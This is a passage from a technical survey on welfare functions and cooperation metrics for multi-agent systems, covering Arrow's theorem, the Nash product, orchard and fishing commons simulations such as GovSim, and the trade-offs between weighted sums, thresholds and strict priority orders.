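- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting can produce a cycle. If three voters rank three options as X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

Arrow's rules take only rankings as input, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the economist Amartya Sen later extended the framework to numerical payoffs and found that, if each party has its own scale and zero, the only rules that meet Arrow's conditions are still dictatorial.

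If a party's scale and zero are arbitrary, its payoffs from two options show only which one it prefers, not how strongly. Suppose party 1 gets 10 from x and 9 from y. Multiplying its payoffs by 1,000 and subtracting 9,000 turns these into 1,000 and 0, but both versions carry the same information, that party 1 prefers x. The size of the gap would mean something only in comparison with a third option, and the independence condition does not allow that comparison. The designer can therefore use only plain rankings, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

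The designer can solve this by adding a fixed third option as a benchmark, such as an agreed bad outcome in which nobody gets any service, and measuring each party's gain from it. Whether "party 1 gains twice as much from x as from y" is true then does not depend on the units used. Ranking by the product of the gains meets the conditions, provided the designer relaxes independence enough to allow the benchmark.

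Shilov and colleagues apply this to farmers who share a limited supply of water. Regulators cannot easily compare what water is worth to farmers with different crops and soils. If farmer i holds water rights cᵢ and receives xᵢ units of water, each worth qᵢ to that farmer, the regulator maximises the product of the terms (qᵢxᵢ)^cᵢ. The logarithm of this product is the sum of cᵢ log qᵢ + cᵢ log xᵢ over all farmers. The allocation does not change the cᵢ log qᵢ terms, so the regulator can ignore the unknown values qᵢ and give each farmer water in proportion to their rights.

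For example, suppose two farmers with equal rights share 90 units of water, and a unit is worth 1 to the first farmer and 3 to the second. Maximising the product of their benefits gives each of them 45 units. Maximising the sum gives all 90 to the second farmer, while maximising the minimum gives 67.5 to the first and 22.5 to the second. The regulator needs to know what a unit is worth to each farmer to maximise the sum or the minimum, but not to maximise the product.

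The choice of benchmark can change the ranking. In the original example, with a benchmark of 0 for everyone, the product ranked C first. If the bad outcome would instead leave party 3 at −10, its benchmark drops to −10, all its gains are 10 larger, and A comes first by 1,100 to 882. A party can therefore do worse under this rule because it has more to lose if cooperation fails, which some people will find unfair.

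For traffic, the benchmark Shilov and colleagues propose is the congestion that results when nobody coordinates the drivers. The equivalent for a group of learners would be the outcome they reach when each follows its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma this outcome is (1,1), so mutual cooperation scores (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4, and (5,0) and (0,5) are excluded because each leaves one player below the benchmark.

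Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider better information about well-being the most promising way around Arrow's theorem. Another proposal is to have everyone grade the options, say from "terrible" to "excellent", and rank them by median grade. This meets Arrow's conditions, suitably restated for grades, but it only helps if "good" means the same thing to everyone, so it also relies on a comparison between people.

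### The welfarism theorem

All the functions so far rank outcomes by the parties' payoffs and nothing else, an approach called welfarism. Hall and colleagues present a theorem that derives it from three conditions. Consider a rule that produces a complete and consistent ranking of at least three outcomes for every possible set of payoffs, and suppose that it satisfies the Pareto principle, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and continuity. Continuity means that if x ranks at least as high as y for a series of payoffs that gets closer and closer to some limit, it still does so at the limit. There is then a continuous function W such that, for all outcomes x and y,

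x ranks at least as high as y exactly when W(v₁(x), …, vₙ(x)) ≥ W(v₁(y), …, vₙ(y)).

The same W applies to every pair of outcomes, so a fact about an outcome can affect the ranking only if it is reflected in a payoff. The theorem does not specify W, but the levels of comparability restrict which functions can be used.

Each condition prevents a practical problem. An equality index used alone breaks the Pareto principle, since it would rank D, where everyone gets 3, above C, where everyone gets more. Without continuity, a tiny measurement error could switch the system between two outcomes with very different welfare.

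To show what goes wrong without independence, Hall and colleagues use the common engineering practice of dividing each party's cost by its range, the highest cost it could face minus the lowest. Suppose outcomes x, y and z cost two parties (2, 4), (4, 2) and (3, 3). Each party's range is 2, so adding the scaled costs gives x a score of 2/2 + 4/2 = 3 and y a score of 4/2 + 2/2 = 3, a tie. If only the costs of z change, to (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6. Then x scores 2/3 + 4/6 = 4/3 and y scores 4/3 + 2/6 = 5/3. Lower scores are better, so x now wins, although the costs of x and y have not changed.

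Anyone who can add or alter an option could exploit this. It can also happen by accident in a group of learning agents, because they discover new behaviours as they train. If a designer normalises by the range observed so far, the ranking of familiar behaviours may keep changing.

Not everyone accepts independence as a requirement. The economist Marc Fleurbaey points out that it prevents a designer from favouring envy-free allocations. Whether Ann envies Bob depends on how she would rank an allocation in which they swapped shares, and independence rules out using that information unless the swap is one of the allocations being compared.

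The Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution also uses ranges, but on purpose. It gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, list one advantage it has over the sum and the product: improving an option never leaves a party worse off. Suppose two parties can have (5, 5) or (4, 5), and the second option improves to (4, 7). The sum and the product both switch from favouring (5, 5) to favouring (4, 7), because the highest sum rises from 10 to 11 and the highest product from 25 to 28. Party 1 drops from 5 to 4 because an option got better for party 2. A designer might reasonably give up independence to avoid that, as long as the choice is deliberate.

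### Rights, procedure and history

Critics of welfarism object that it leaves out how an outcome came about. Suppose the agents reach B, with its payoffs of 6 each, by agreement in one case and by threats in another. A welfarist designer has to rank the two cases equally because the payoffs are the same.

In one example from the debate, Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and a transfer would take a little from Peter and give it to Paul. In a second case, Peter is poor and Paul is rich, but the transfer still goes from Peter to Paul. Paul favours the transfer in both cases and Peter opposes it. A designer who looks only at these preferences has to judge the two transfers alike, which seems absurd.

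Welfarists have a good answer to this case, which is to use more information about welfare. If payoffs show who is worse off, the minimum payoff rises when Peter is rich and falls when he is poor. The case of the threats is harder because its payoffs really are identical.

Sen showed that rights can conflict even with the Pareto principle. Two men, Prude and Lewd, must decide who, if anyone, reads a controversial novel. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread. If each man has the right to decide whether he reads it, "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", which completes a cycle.

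The conflict arises because both men have preferences about each other's private affairs, and a designer could respond by ignoring such preferences. Some theorists argue instead that Sen's condition does not properly describe a right. A designer who sees rights as limits on what agents may do can exclude forbidden behaviour first and then rank only what remains.

Procedure also matters in practice. Hall and colleagues cite research showing that people's acceptance of an allocation depends partly on how it came about. A welfarist can respond by counting fair treatment as part of each party's payoff. This keeps the theory welfarist but makes payoffs much harder to measure. The designer could instead rank whole histories and penalise threats directly, but that means giving up strict welfarism.

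Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a more limited form of protection by maximising a weighted sum subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose. In the original example, a designer who requires every party to get at least 2 must reject A, and C then has the highest sum. Requiring at least 5 leaves only B. Raising this floor as far as possible always selects the option with the highest minimum payoff, so protecting the worst-off party is a special case of their method. A strict floor gives up continuity, since with a floor of 2, a payoff of 1.99 rules an option out and 2.01 does not. It also protects people only from low payoffs, so it may allow a violation of rights that does not produce one.

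### When designers choose differently

A designer who controls every agent can pick one welfare function for all of them. When several designers build agents separately, each may choose a defensible welfare function, and the agents may then fail to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues study this with an asymmetric version of the earlier game about two people planning an evening together. If both go to a Bach concert, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both go to a Stravinsky concert, each gets 2. If they go to different concerts, they get nothing.

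Bach has the higher sum, 5 to 4, and Stravinsky has the higher minimum, 2 to 1. The products tie at 4, but choosing the concert by tossing a fair coin that both players can see gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5. So each function leads to a different plan. If player 1's designer uses the sum and player 2's uses the minimum, the players go to different concerts and get nothing, which is the worst result by all of these functions.

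The researchers also trained agents in a more complicated game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins. The players can take some coins only together, and these benefit one player more than the other. Each player can also take certain coins alone. The sum of the players' payoffs is highest if they always take the shared coins. A second welfare function, which penalises inequality, favours sometimes letting the disadvantaged player take a coin alone. Each agent learned to cooperate according to its own welfare function and to punish a partner that seemed to be cheating.

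Stastny and colleagues scored each pair from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for the best possible result by at least one of the two functions. Pairs scored 0.82 when both players used the sum and 0.95 when both penalised inequality. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 when the favoured player used the sum and 0.92 when the disadvantaged player did. A likely explanation is that the favoured player in the low-scoring pairs treats its partner's occasional solo coin as cheating and retaliates. When the disadvantaged player uses the sum, it never takes a solo coin, so no dispute arises.

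Welfare functions do not always disagree. Stastny and colleagues consider a game with equilibria whose payoffs are (15, 10) and (1, 11). The first has the higher sum, product and minimum, and no welfare function that treats the players equally would rank the second higher. In symmetric games, where the players could swap places without changing anything, the same fair coin toss is best under all such functions, provided the players can observe it. Disagreement is most likely when the parties are in different positions and several outcomes are reasonable.

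For those cases, the researchers built agents that accept more than one welfare function. When such an agent detects that its partner is using a different function, it chooses again from its own list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions it accepts. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. Making both flexible also gave 0.91.

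However, an agent that accepts both functions will end up following the one its partner insists on, so a designer can gain by building an agent that accepts only the function the designer prefers. If every designer does this, the agents will again go to different concerts.

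## Measuring how a group behaves

A welfare function can rank joint behaviours only if the designer knows how each one turns out for each party. The examples so far gave the payoffs. A designer with a running system has only records of what the agents did and received, and has to calculate a metric from them.

A metric lets the designer compare training runs that nobody has time to watch, notice when a group's behaviour changes, and train the agents to raise the metric's value. But a metric measures only the recorded information that its formula uses. For example, *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) points out that a group's total resources do not show whether one agent did all the work or whether the group got them by coercion.

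Mixed-motive groups have no shared reward to use as the metric. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers agreed that total reward is important but had little consensus on how to measure cooperation.

### Four measures and an orchard

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced four measures that researchers still use, designed for a game in which agents walk around a grid collecting apples. Apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of producing an apple if more than four apples are close by, 5% if there are three or four, 1% if there are one or two, and 0% if there are none. If agents strip a patch bare, it therefore stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

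Each agent can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses any reward directly, but the one that was hit misses the chance to collect apples.

Suppose N agents play for T steps, and agent i collects a total reward of Rᵢ. The measures, each averaged over episodes, are:

- **Efficiency:** U = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T, the group's total reward per step.
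- **Equality:** E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), which is one minus the Gini coefficient. The top of the fraction adds up the gaps between agents, counting each pair twice, and the bottom scales the result by the group's total reward.
- **Sustainability:** S = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i receives a reward.
- **Peace:** P = (NT − steps lost to time-outs) / T, the average number of agents in play.

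With twelve agents and 1,000 steps, sustainability is about 500 if the agents collect apples at a steady rate throughout. If they collect at a steady rate but the apples run out after 400 steps, it is about 200. Peace is 12 if nobody uses the beam. If the agents score 48 hits, they lose 48 × 25 = 1,200 steps in total, and peace falls to 10.8.

The sustainability score depends on when agents collect rewards, not on whether any apples are left. Agents that waited and then stripped the orchard in the last 100 steps would score about 950, far more than agents that harvested steadily and left the orchard healthy. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of multi-agent test games, instead counts the apples remaining on the map.

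If one agent gets everything, equality is 1/12 rather than 0 in a group of twelve and 1/2 in a group of two, so scores from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. Some training methods also change the agents' rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measures the original rewards, so a method cannot raise its efficiency score just by giving the agents extra reward.

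### Twelve learners and three phases

Perolat and colleagues put twelve Q-learners in the orchard, each learning only from the apples it collected, and tracked the four measures over several thousand episodes. The group went through three phases.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful. The agents began by moving at random and eating any apples they came across, and efficiency was already close to its peak. They gradually learned to head for the densest patches. They also found no benefit in using the beam and mostly stopped, so peace rose.

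By about episode 900, the agents had each become so good at harvesting that the apples could not grow back fast enough. At the worst point, they emptied the orchard about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

Efficiency and sustainability began to recover around episode 1,500 and ended slightly above their original levels, while peace fell steadily. The agents learned that when apples were scarce, hitting a rival with the beam left more for themselves, and they later began doing this when apples were less scarce too. Each hit removed one harvester from the orchard for 25 steps, so fewer agents were eating at any moment and the apples had time to regrow. With the beam disabled, sustainability ended up considerably lower.

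A designer who tracked only efficiency and sustainability would have seen a collapse followed by a full recovery, and would have ranked the violent final phase as the group's best. The peace measure shows how the agents achieved that recovery. But peace alone would also have misled the designer, because it rose while the agents were learning the habits that ruined the orchard.

Whether the final phase was a success depends on what a time-out represents. If the agents were boats disabling one another at sea, few designers would be happy with the outcome. But if the agents had agreed on a rota and used the beam to enforce it, the peace score would be just as low, because the formula measures only absences, not the reasons for them.

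The group could also have earned more total reward than it did in the final phase. Perolat and colleagues estimated what agents would earn depending on how many used the beam. Late in training, the average return was highest when seven agents did not use it. But each agent earned more by using it, whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for every agent to use it. The four measures describe only the behaviour that occurred, so a designer needs a comparison like this one to find out how much better the group could have done.

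Equality became important when the researchers added walls to the orchard. In areas with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep the others out could take most of the apples for a long time. On one map, where some areas were more fertile than others, the other agents never caught up.

Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) also used the measures as training targets in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* They ranked pairs of episodes from a version of the same game by a chosen measure, then trained a model to predict rewards that fit those rankings, using only what individual agents could see. They trained the agents on the predicted rewards. By changing the measure, they could steer the same agents towards sustainability, equality or peace. They tested the method only in this game, so it may not work as well elsewhere. They also divided peace by the number of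 agents, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 and makes groups of different sizes easier to compare.

### Equal but worse for everyone

Ranking behaviour by equality alone violates the Pareto principle, as the earlier comparison of C and D showed. The equality scores of A, B, C and D are 0.71, 1, 0.83 and 1. D therefore ties with B for first place, although D gives each party only 3 and B gives each party 6.

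Hall and colleagues give an even simpler example, using costs instead of payoffs. Under one decision, two agents have costs of 1 and 2, and under another, they each have a cost of 3. The Gini coefficient of the first pair is 2/12, or 1/6, because the gap of 1 counts twice and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 3. For the second pair it is 0. A lower coefficient means more equality, so the second decision ranks higher, even though it gives both agents higher costs. Other common measures of inequality, including the Jain index, the Hoover index and the coefficient of variation, rank the decisions the same way.

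Any outcome that treats everyone identically gets a perfect score on these measures, however bad it is. In the orchard, twelve agents that collected one apple each and then stood still would have an equality of 1. Hall and colleagues consider such measures useful for describing a system's inequality, but warn that optimising them can make everyone worse off.

Equality also depends on where zero lies on the payoff scale. Adding 100 to every payoff in A raises its equality from 0.71 to 0.98, though the gaps between the parties do not change. Negative rewards can make the score meaningless. If one agent ends with 3 and another with −2, the formula gives an equality of −1.5.

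### Who does the work

The apples in Perolat and colleagues' game grow back on their own, so agents can cooperate just by limiting how many they pick. Many shared resources need maintenance, and none of the four measures shows which agents provide it.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) studies this with a game called Cleanup. Apples grow in a field only if the water supply is clean enough, and waste keeps building up in the water. An agent has to leave the field to remove waste and earns nothing for doing so. Each agent does better by staying to eat apples while others clean, but if nobody cleans, no apples grow.

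The researchers measured contribution to the public good by counting how much waste the group removed. This helps explain a low total reward, since the agents may not be cleaning, or they may be cleaning but wasting their rewards on punishment. Agents in this game can fine one another. Each fine subtracts 1 from the punisher's reward and 50 from the target's, which cancels out the reward from 51 apples.

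In Harvest, the researchers' version of the orchard game, fines replace time-outs. Some agents had an extra penalty in their training reward for earning less than others. They learned to fine agents that ate too much, and the orchard lasted longer. But the fines cancelled much of the gain, so the group did much better by apples eaten than by total reward. A designer looking only at total reward could have missed how well the orchard was doing, while a count of apples leaves out the reward lost to fines.

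Contribution to the public good is a total, so it does not reveal how the agents divide the work. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, added a measure for this. Let Lᵢ be the number of steps agent i spends cleaning. Equality of labour is

M = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Lᵢ − Lⱼ|) / (2(N − 1) Σᵢ Lᵢ).

This is the equality formula applied to work instead of reward, with N − 1 in place of N so that the score is 0 when one agent does all the work.

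Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play a harder version of Cleanup, in which attempts to clean failed half the time. One method gave both agents the average of their two rewards. Their own method gave each agent a reward that combined concern for the other's reward with a preference for equal rewards. Total cleaning was almost the same, at 0.28 and 0.30 on their scale, but equality of labour was 0.0 with the averaged reward and 0.74 with their method. Under the averaged reward, one agent always did all the cleaning while the other ate, and the pair earned 42% less in total.

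In that case, equality of reward was also low, so it would have partly revealed the problem. It was less useful for a third method, based on the inequality penalties that Hughes and colleagues had used. Pairs using this method had a fairly high equality of reward, at 0.60, but an equality of labour of only 0.22. Often one agent still did nearly all the cleaning, and the other compensated mainly by leaving some of the apples.

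Unequal work is not always a problem. Hughes and colleagues found that some groups of five agents did well with two of them cleaning consistently. If those two split all the cleaning equally, equality of labour would be only 0.25. A company that owns all five agents may welcome this specialisation, but if each agent has a different owner, the owners of the two cleaners may reasonably object.

Most measures of group behaviour suit only one game. SocialJax counts cleaned water tiles in its version of Cleanup, and in another game it counts how often agents collect coins of their own colour. These counts are easy to interpret, but researchers cannot use them to compare cooperation across games. Du and colleagues call for general measures that capture the same ideas.

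### Survival and over-use in GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of measurement to language models in a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month, each agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches then become public and the agents discuss them. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, but if it falls below 5 tons it never recovers. The agents can catch 50 tons a month in total, or 10 each, without reducing a full stock.

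A simulation lasts up to twelve months. Survival time is the number of months before the resource collapses, and survival rate is the share of simulations that last all twelve. Survival time shows how long the resource lasted, whereas Perolat and colleagues' sustainability measure gives only the average timing of rewards. Survival time does not measure how well the agents use the resource, because a group that never fishes survives all twelve months and catches nothing.

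GovSim therefore also measures efficiency, which is the total catch divided by the 600 tons that the group could take over twelve months by catching 50 tons every month. Five agents that empty a full lake in the first month score 100/600, or 17%. Five cautious agents that each catch 5 tons per month score 50%, even though the lake survives. Dividing by a fixed maximum makes the score more informative than the total catch alone.

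Over-use is the percentage of individual catches that exceed the sustainable limit. It can reveal greedy behaviour before the resource collapses. But the published formula compares each agent's catch with the limit for the whole group. Under the formula as written, five agents could take 20 tons each and empty the lake with no over-use recorded, because no single catch exceeds the group limit of 50 tons. Piatti and colleagues report over-use of 39% for groups that behaved much like this, so their software probably applied a stricter limit.

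The table gives some of their results, averaged over three scenarios. The last row comes from a test in which a selfish agent joined four GPT-4o agents after three months.

| Model | Survival rate | Survival time (months) | Efficiency | Equality | Over-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-70B** | 0% | 1.0 | 17% | 91% | 39% |
| **GPT-4-turbo** | 40% | 6.6 | 52% | 94% | 16% |
| **GPT-4o** | 53% | 9.3 | 55% | 94% | 11% |
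| **GPT-4o with selfish newcomer** | 33% | 6.6 | 31% | 72% | 16% |

Equality was almost the same for the best model as for one that destroyed the resource in the first month of every simulation. The Llama agents took too much, but in similar amounts. But equality fell by 22 percentage points when the selfish newcomer arrived, so it did help detect a different problem.

GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4-turbo is also larger in survival time than in efficiency. GPT-4o groups lasted 41% longer on average but caught only 6% more.

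### What later studies measured

Piatti and colleagues found that only the most capable models of 2024 could sustain the resource. Reminding the agents what would happen if everyone took too much added four months to the average survival time. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of the experiment and found that large models could succeed with or without the reminder, while small ones failed without it. They also found that strong models could lead weaker ones in the same group to behave more sustainably.

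Capability is only part of the explanation. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation. A model's instructions can also matter a great deal. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without letting the agents talk to each other. The total gain was 207 when each agent tried to predict what the others would do, and 400 when each instead worked out a division of labour from its assigned role and the shared situation. A GovSim score therefore describes a model in a particular set-up. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also warns that behaviour in stylised games may not carry over to real use.

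The balance of power between agents also affects how a group behaves. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a pool of money that doubled each round, up to $120. When the agents had equal power, GPT-5 and o3 kept the pool going for all twelve rounds in every run. When one agent was a "king", who could see what the others had taken and then take as much of the remainder as it liked, the pool never lasted twelve rounds with GPT-5 and did so in 40% of runs with o3.

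Borah changed the over-use measure to count how often an agent takes more than its equal share of the sustainable total, with separate figures for the king and the others. This shows who is responsible for the damage. The original percentage covers the whole group, so it could be the same whether one member is very greedy or everyone is occasionally greedy.

Borah's results also show that a measure reused in a new game can rank groups wrongly. Among equals, groups of GPT-5 agents had an efficiency of 1.00 and earned 925 in total, while groups of GPT-4o agents had an efficiency of 0.81 but earned 1,052. Agents in GovSim gain only from what they take, but in Borah's game they also receive a share of whatever they leave in the pool, so taking less can earn the group more. The efficiency formula still treats the largest sustainable harvest as ideal, so it ranks the GPT-5 groups above the GPT-4o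 groups, even though the GPT-4o groups earned more.

A group can survive to the end without cooperating throughout. In successful runs with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little in the early rounds and then a large share in the last one. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests for language models in mixed-motive games, has a separate measure for agents that abandon cooperation in the final round. It also records how often an agent takes advantage of a cooperative partner and what motives the agent gives for its choices, though these may not be its actual motives.

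A survival measure can also hide the loss of group members. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) extended GovSim so that agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law could set catch limits, share out savings or expel a member. Each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish per round and dropped out permanently if it could not get them. In the hardest version, the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28 units, enough for only four agents.

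Rehm's main measure, "intact-community survival", counts a run as a success if the group lasts twelve rounds and nobody drops out from hunger. Despite the name, a group that expels members can still count as a success. With ordinary settings, 2.5% of runs succeeded. Letting the models reason longer raised this to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs), as did giving the group a shared reserve of 100 units at the start.

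The two changes were equally good by this measure. But Rehm also recorded expulsions, and all 11 successful groups with longer reasoning had expelled at least one member. This reduced demand on the lake, much as the beam had reduced demand on the orchard. Of the 11 successful groups with a reserve, 10 still had all five members.

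## Choosing between one score and several

Whether longer reasoning or a shared reserve was better for Rehm's fishing groups depends on how much an expulsion matters, which neither the survival measure nor the count of expulsions can settle. A designer with several measures has four main options:

- **Weighted sum:** multiply each measure by a weight and add up the results.
- **Minimum thresholds:** require an acceptable level on some measures, then maximise another.
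- **Strict order of priority:** rank by the most important measure and use the next one only to break ties.
- **No merging:** report every measure, and show how much of one the group must give up to get more of another.

### The Societal Stability Score

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues used a weighted sum to compare sets of rules for language-model agents. Six agents move around a grid of 36 squares for 40 turns. Three gather wood for a shelter, and three gather stone and gems for a market. Each turn, an agent takes one action, such as gathering, depositing, sending a message, stealing or attacking. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has deposited the least, so an agent can protect itself by working harder or by harming a rival.

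The Societal Stability Score of a run is

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C).

P is productivity, the average completion of the two projects. V is the share of agents alive at the end. C is conflict, the number of attacks and thefts divided by 10, capped at 1.

The researchers tested four constitutions (short sets of written rules) in ten runs each. The first told agents to sabotage their opponents and hoard resources. The second told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the third after reading a description of the game. The fourth came from an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly revised the rules and the program kept versions that scored well.

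| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial** | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| **Helpful, harmless, honest** | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| **Written by Claude** | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| **Evolved** | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The helpful, harmless and honest agents spent 62% of their actions on messages and other social behaviour. Under the evolved constitution, whose first rule was to deposit needed resources immediately, that share fell to 0.9%.

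The researchers also tried 27 combinations of weights, and the evolved constitution always scored higher than the helpful one, which always scored higher than the adversarial one. This order was guaranteed because each constitution is at least as good as the next on every measure. The weights can change the order of only one pair in the table, Claude's constitution and the helpful one. Claude's was more productive but had more conflict, and the researchers left it out of the check. Conflict would have to count more than 2.3 times as much as productivity to put the helpful one ahead, which is far outside the range tested.

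### Problems with the score

The weights would matter more for other societies. Maximal conflict lowers the score by 0.2, which a 40-point rise in productivity offsets. With two survivors, a peaceful society with 30% productivity scores 0.25, the same as a society with 70% productivity and maximal conflict. If the violent society completes both projects, it scores 0.4, more than Claude's constitution. After ten aggressive acts, further attacks lower the score only if they reduce productivity or survival.

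The cut-off at zero hides differences between failures. The adversarial society's score before the cut-off is 0.131 − 0.200, or about −0.07. A society with maximal conflict, no deposits and no survivors would score −0.2, but both get a reported score of 0. Kumar and colleagues justify the cut-off by assuming that social welfare cannot be negative, but a designer trying to repair a failing society needs to know whether it is improving.

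The published formula applies the cut-off to each run before averaging, which also favours erratic societies. Suppose half of a society's runs score 0.4 and the other half −0.2. The average is 0.1, but the cut-off replaces the negative scores with zero and raises the average to 0.2, which is higher than that of a society that reliably scores 0.15. The published code for the evolutionary search has no cut-off, so the search may have avoided this problem.

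Survival adds 0.1 to the score of every society except the adversarial one, so it does not affect the order of the other three. The Overseer eliminates four of the six agents under any constitution, which limits survival to 33% and the total score to 0.6. The survival term therefore only distinguishes societies in which agents also kill one another, although the researchers say it protects the worst-off. They also define success as completing both projects with at least one survivor on each team, but the score does not depend on which teams the survivors belong to.

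The researchers report that the evolved constitution scored 123% higher than the helpful one, but that percentage depends on where zero is. The improvement is 206% without the constant 0.1 for survival, and 68% when measured from −0.2, the lowest possible score before the cut-off. But wherever zero is, the evolved constitution's lead over the helpful one is 3.7 times as large as Claude's lead over it.

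### Outcomes that no weights select

A weighted sum assumes that a point on one measure is always worth the same amount of another, which can exclude reasonable compromises. Suppose three joint behaviours score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for output and peace. None is at least as good as another on both measures, but no weights put the compromise, (4, 4), first. With weights of one half each, it gets 4 and the extremes get 5, and any other weights favour one of the extremes even more. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a general limitation of weighted sums.

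The limitation matters less if the designer cares only about averages, because alternating between the two extremes gives (5, 5), which is better than the compromise on both measures. But alternating can't replace the compromise if every episode has to be acceptable.

Weights are also hard to choose in advance. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, say that engineers usually work partly blind, guessing some weights, training an agent, looking at its behaviour and then adjusting the weights. Doubling the weight on power output does not necessarily double the power. The engineers may also make decisions that someone else should make, such as how much flood risk a government should accept in return for more hydroelectric power.

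### Minimum thresholds

With a threshold, a designer can limit accidents to five a month without deciding how many deliveries an accident is worth. This works well when there is a legal limit, or when improvements beyond a certain point hardly matter. However, as with a floor on payoffs, a small change in the threshold can greatly affect the ranking. A conflict limit of 5% rules out Claude's constitution, while a limit of 10% puts it in second place.

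If the limit applies to an average, as it usually does in constrained reinforcement learning, a system that alternates between months with no accidents and months with ten still passes. There may also be no behaviour that stays within the limit. One rule in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) deals with this by ranking behaviours that exceed the limit by how close they come to meeting it.

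Thresholds can also produce inconsistent comparisons, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Suppose the limit is an average of five accidents a month. Plan A makes 40 deliveries a day with 5 accidents a month, and plan B makes 100 deliveries with 7 accidents. A ranks higher because B breaks the limit. Now suppose each plan runs only half the time, and a quiet plan with 10 deliveries and 1 accident runs the other half. The combination with A averages 25 deliveries and 3 accidents, and the one with B averages 55 deliveries and 4 accidents. Both meet the limit, so B's combination ranks higher because it makes more deliveries, even though both include the same quiet plan.

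### A strict order of priority

With a strict order of priority, no gain on a lower measure can make up for any loss on a higher one. If conflict comes first and productivity second, the helpful constitution beats Claude's, because no amount of productivity can make up for 9% conflict.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes a "Safety First" condition, under which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every safe one. A designer who accepts this condition must give up all output if that reduces the probability of an accident from one in a billion to zero. The researchers recommend ranking objectives in strict priority order only when they cannot be traded off, which they say may be uncommon in practice.

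When measures are continuous, exact ties are rare, so the lower-priority measures may almost never affect the ranking. Treating small differences as ties can create a cycle. Suppose options X, Y and Z have safety scores of 1.00, 0.92 and 0.84 and outputs of 1, 2 and 3, and the designer ignores safety differences below 0.1. Y then beats X and Z beats Y on output, but X beats Z on safety.

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) approximates a priority order with very unequal weights. If differences below 0.01 do not matter, the lower-priority of two measures gets a weight of 1 and the higher-priority one gets (1 + 1)/0.01 = 200. A third measure ranked above these needs a weight of 20,200, and a fourth needs about 2 million.

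The researchers apply this to 98 versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing some people to save others. In one version, an agent can let a trolley kill five people, switch it to a track where it kills three, or push one person in front of it, killing only that person. If the first priority is not to harm anyone directly and the second is to minimise deaths, the scores are 0.995 for doing nothing, 0.997 for switching and 0.004 for pushing. The actions are ranked as intended, but switching scores only 0.002 higher than doing nothing, even though it results in two fewer deaths.

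A high score can therefore be easy to get. In a related scenario, a standard policy-gradient learner trained only to complete its task scored 0.192, and one whose reward also included the moral costs scored 0.996. But an agent that acted at random scored 0.955, probably because it rarely pushed anyone.

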